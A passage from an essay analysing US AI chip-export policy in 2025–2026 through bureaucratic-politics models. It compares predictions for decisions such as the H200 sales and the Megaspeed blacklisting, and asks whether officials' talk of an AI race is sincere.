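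Thompson similarly describes the White House as a place where "different barons control different fiefdoms" and improvise under a president who sees politics as a series of deals. In Thompson's account, each official runs his own area with little interference, whereas in Allison's, officials fight over the same decision. The tariff exemption for AI fits Thompson's description, and the quarrel over Megaspeed fits Allison's.

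People often summarise Allison's bargaining model as "where you stand depends on where you sit". The saying fits Commerce, which exists partly to promote American exports and which, under Biden too, proposed looser limits on chips than other departments wanted. But Bessent pushed for tighter limits, even though he was leading the trade talks with Beijing and had more reason than most to fear upsetting them. Curi and Caputo note that Bessent and Lutnick had both wanted to be Treasury secretary and had clashed over trade policy ever since.

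Five decisions allow a rough comparison between predicting policy from who controlled the last step and predicting it from what a government that wanted dominance would do.

| Decision | Who controlled the last step | What their position predicts | What the aim of dominance predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell sales, October 2025 | Trump, with his main advisers nearly all opposed | Refusal | Refusal or sale | Refusal |
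| H200 sales, December 2025 | Trump, hearing many advisers | Unclear | Refusal or sale | Sale |
| Fable 5 directive, June 2026 | Commerce, after White House meetings | Leniency, judging by its chip policy | No limits on American users | A ban that cut off all users |
| Blacklisting Megaspeed, May to mid-November 2026 | Commerce | Delay | Prompt action | Delay |
| Rule on data centres, November 2026 | The Treasury and National Security Council | New limits | New limits, but sooner | New limits |

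In this small sample, knowing who controlled the decision predicts the outcome better than assuming the aim was dominance. The first method is right three times, unclear once and wrong once. The second is right about the content of the November rule but not its timing, unclear on the two chip sales and wrong about the rest. However, this comparison overstates how well the first method predicts, because most of these officials' positions became public only after the event. Lutnick, for example, opposed the Blackwell sales but then spent much of 2026 resisting restrictions. An outsider also could not easily have guessed that the Treasury would end up writing a Commerce Department rule.

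Rivalry between officials does not explain why Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, before the Senate had confirmed either Bessent or Lutnick. Nor does it explain why Biden's departments, which also disagreed, tightened the chip rules at every major revision.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner raised a more general objection to Allison in 1972. Presidents choose the officials who bargain, and they can overrule or replace them. If the account of the three approvals is right, Trump let Lutnick delay for six months and then took him to Asia. A president determined to keep chips from China could have dismissed him in June, so Lutnick was able to delay partly because Trump did not much mind.

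### Causes that can work together

Of the three explanations, only deal-making necessarily conflicts with the race reading, because it gives officials a different aim. If private enrichment were the government's settled aim, that would also contradict muddling through, in which officials share no settled aim. Bauerle Danzman makes a weaker claim. She accepts that some capable people in the administration may want a coherent technology strategy, but thinks the system around them rewards extraction.

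Rivalry between officials fits either reading. Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports Rift in Trump Administration Over Nvidia Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes the dispute as one between two approaches to the AI race. Bessent wanted to restrict China's access, and Lutnick wanted to make China dependent on American suppliers. On that account, Bessent held the denial version of the race reading and Lutnick held the market version. Both wanted to win the race, but policy went back and forth because the president never chose between them.

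Lutnick's reported warning about a trade war suggests another aim, keeping peace with Beijing. Company influence is a third possible reason for the delay. Curi and Caputo cite a *New York Times* report that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. A source in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* claims that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. His delay would still fit the market version of the race explanation if he wanted China to depend on American chips. But if he wanted to protect the trade talks or help Nvidia, the department in charge of chip controls was not racing for dominance.

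Lobbying and rivalry fit muddling through more easily. Lindblom expected companies to complain about rules that hurt them and officials to take up whatever their colleagues had neglected. The Treasury roughly matched the second expectation when it pursued the chips that Commerce had left alone, although the Treasury took about a year to do so.

A profit motive does not prove that race talk is insincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 warning that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that invests in the chips, energy and data centres such a race would need. He may have believed what he wrote and invested accordingly. Altman's talk of a Chinese Manhattan Project could likewise have been both a sales pitch and something he believed.

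Talk of a race is better evidence of belief when it goes against the speaker's interests. Bessent called AI a race while pressing for limits that could have wrecked his own negotiations with Beijing, which is some evidence that he meant it, even if he also enjoyed defeating Lutnick. Huang's argument that America wins by selling chips to China has done Nvidia no harm, so it is very weak evidence of what he believes.
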